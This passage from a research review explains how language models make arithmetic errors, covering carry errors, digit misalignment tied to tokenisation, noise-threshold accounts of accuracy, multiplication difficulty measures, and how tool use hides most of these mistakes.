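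The method requires the correct answer in advance, and the researchers used the most effective α for each layer and operation. The results therefore show that the models can turn the wave pattern into an answer, but not that they had computed that answer. A practical repair would have to sharpen the pattern without using the correct answer.

The researchers also tried a simpler intervention that did not require knowing the correct answer. In Llama-3.2-3B, they looked for layers after which the probes could no longer decode the correct result, and removed one such layer at a time. This improved accuracy in one of three attempts for multiplication, from 90.4% to 92.9%, and in all three for division. A few layers may therefore disrupt a result that earlier layers had begun to compute. But the probes could decode few correct results in the early layers, so the researchers do not consider removing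 layers a general way to fix errors.

### Frontier models without tools

Larger models also make carry errors when they add without a calculator. In *AI-rithmetic* (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026), researchers at Google asked several frontier models to add pairs of numbers with 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. The models included Claude Opus 4.1, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Accuracy fell well below 100% as the numbers grew longer, and most of the models made some errors by 20 digits.

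Two kinds of mistake accounted for 87.9% of the errors by Claude Opus 4.1, 62.9% by GPT-5 and 92.4% by Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the first, a close carry error, the model carries when the column to the right adds up to 9, or fails to carry when it adds up to 10. Most of Claude's errors were of this kind. These totals include any carry from further right, so they correspond exactly to carry potentials from 0.9 up to 1.1. The noisy quantisation model predicts the most errors in the middle of this range, but Bie and colleagues treated all close carries alike.

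The second kind of error is misalignment, which was more common in GPT-5 and Gemini. The model adds as if one of the numbers were shifted by one or more columns. For 555,555 + 123,456, a shift of one column would mean adding 5,555,550 and 123,456. Claude and GPT-4o most often shifted a number by three columns, while the Gemini models usually shifted by one.

These shifts match how the models seem to split numbers. Claude and GPT models appear to use tokens of up to three digits, and Gemini uses single-digit tokens. GPT-5 was also more accurate when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which left no shorter token at the end. Misalignment is therefore mainly a failure to track each digit's place. It can substantially change the leading digits of the answer, so a model that reliably checked its answer against the rough size of the sum should catch many of these errors.

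Bie and colleagues found that close carry errors were largely independent of one another. If a model fails at each close carry with probability p, it gets all n right with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. With a 2% failure rate, it would get all 15 close carries in a sum right 74% of the time. In sums with exactly 15 close carries, this rule roughly matched where most models made their first carry error, although several did better than predicted on the last close carry.

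Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, argue instead that small errors in attention build up over a calculation until they cross a threshold. They tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, all of which could reason before answering. Their formula has two fitted parameters, a noise rate r and the number of directions q in which an error can occur. If q is 2, it simplifies to

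accuracy = 1 − exp(−1/(r·c²)),

where c is the length of the task. With an illustrative r of 0.0004, accuracy is 99.8% for 20 digits, 63% for 50 and 22% for 100. If each digit instead had the same independent chance of error, and accuracy at 50 digits were again 63%, it would be 83% at 20 digits and 40% at 100. The threshold account therefore predicts a long stretch of nearly perfect answers followed by a steeper fall.

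The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because sums with exactly 15 close carries tend to have similar lengths, so a failure rate that rises with length could look constant among them. Raju and Netrapalli's formula fitted multiplication in all three models and ordinary addition in two of them. It failed completely for Gemini 2.5 Pro's additions, except when the prompt required a specific digit-by-digit method. They suggest that Gemini 2.5 Pro may otherwise use different methods for different lengths, in which case one noise level cannot describe all its errors.

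Gemini 2.5 Flash also multiplied better when prompted to write numbers as polynomials, with each digit attached to a power of x that marks its place. It did better than Gemini 2.5 Pro did with an ordinary prompt. Keeping track of digit positions is therefore a problem in multiplication too, even when a model can write out its working.

*Multiplication in Multimodal LLMs* (Balter, Jerzak and Jerzak, 2026) measures the difficulty of a multiplication problem by multiplying its total number of digits by its number of non-zero digits. For example, 47 × 36 has a difficulty of 16, and two five-digit numbers without zeros have a difficulty of 100. Across Gemini, Qwen, OpenAI and xAI models, accuracy often approached zero above 100. In separate checks, the models read the numbers correctly more than 99% of the time from text, images and audio. Most errors must therefore have arisen after the model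 read the digits, although reading digits correctly does not guarantee a representation precise enough for multiplication.

Newer models have passed that limit. *LLM Mental Math* (2025), an informal test updated in June 2026, asked models seven multiplication questions five times each. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3 got all 35 right. In May 2025, no model solved the hardest question, 987,654,321 × 123,456,789, which has a difficulty of 324 on Balter and colleagues' measure. The test is small, and this product may appear in training text, but the results show that the earlier fall in accuracy was not a fixed limit of language models.

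### How far the small-model findings carry over

Carry errors have the best support across model sizes. They occur near the same boundaries in small Qwen and Gemma models and in Claude Opus 4.1. But the only evidence from frontier models is their answers, which do not show whether the models represent a continuous carry potential. The tasks also differ, since the small models added three or more numbers of 10 or 12 digits and the frontier models added two numbers of up to 100 digits.

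Writing out the working changes what a model has to represent. A model that starts with the units column has already computed each carry when it reaches the next column, so it does not have to estimate the rest of the sum. *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested addition with written working and found that accuracy generally fell as the numbers grew longer, but problems with longer chains of carries were not consistently harder. The noise level measured when a model answers immediately may therefore not predict its errors when it reasons first.

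The evidence for parity-preserving errors is much narrower. The clearest case is one two-billion-parameter Qwen model, and similarly sized models from other families do not show them. Researchers could test frontier models for the effect without access to their hidden states. They could ask for products without intermediate steps and check whether the first wrong digit in each incorrect answer has the same parity as the correct digit.

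Tools hide most of these errors from users. When Gemini 2.5 Pro could run code, it usually calculated the sum with a short program and was much more accurate. Bie and colleagues traced its remaining mistakes to not using the tool or copying the result incorrectly.
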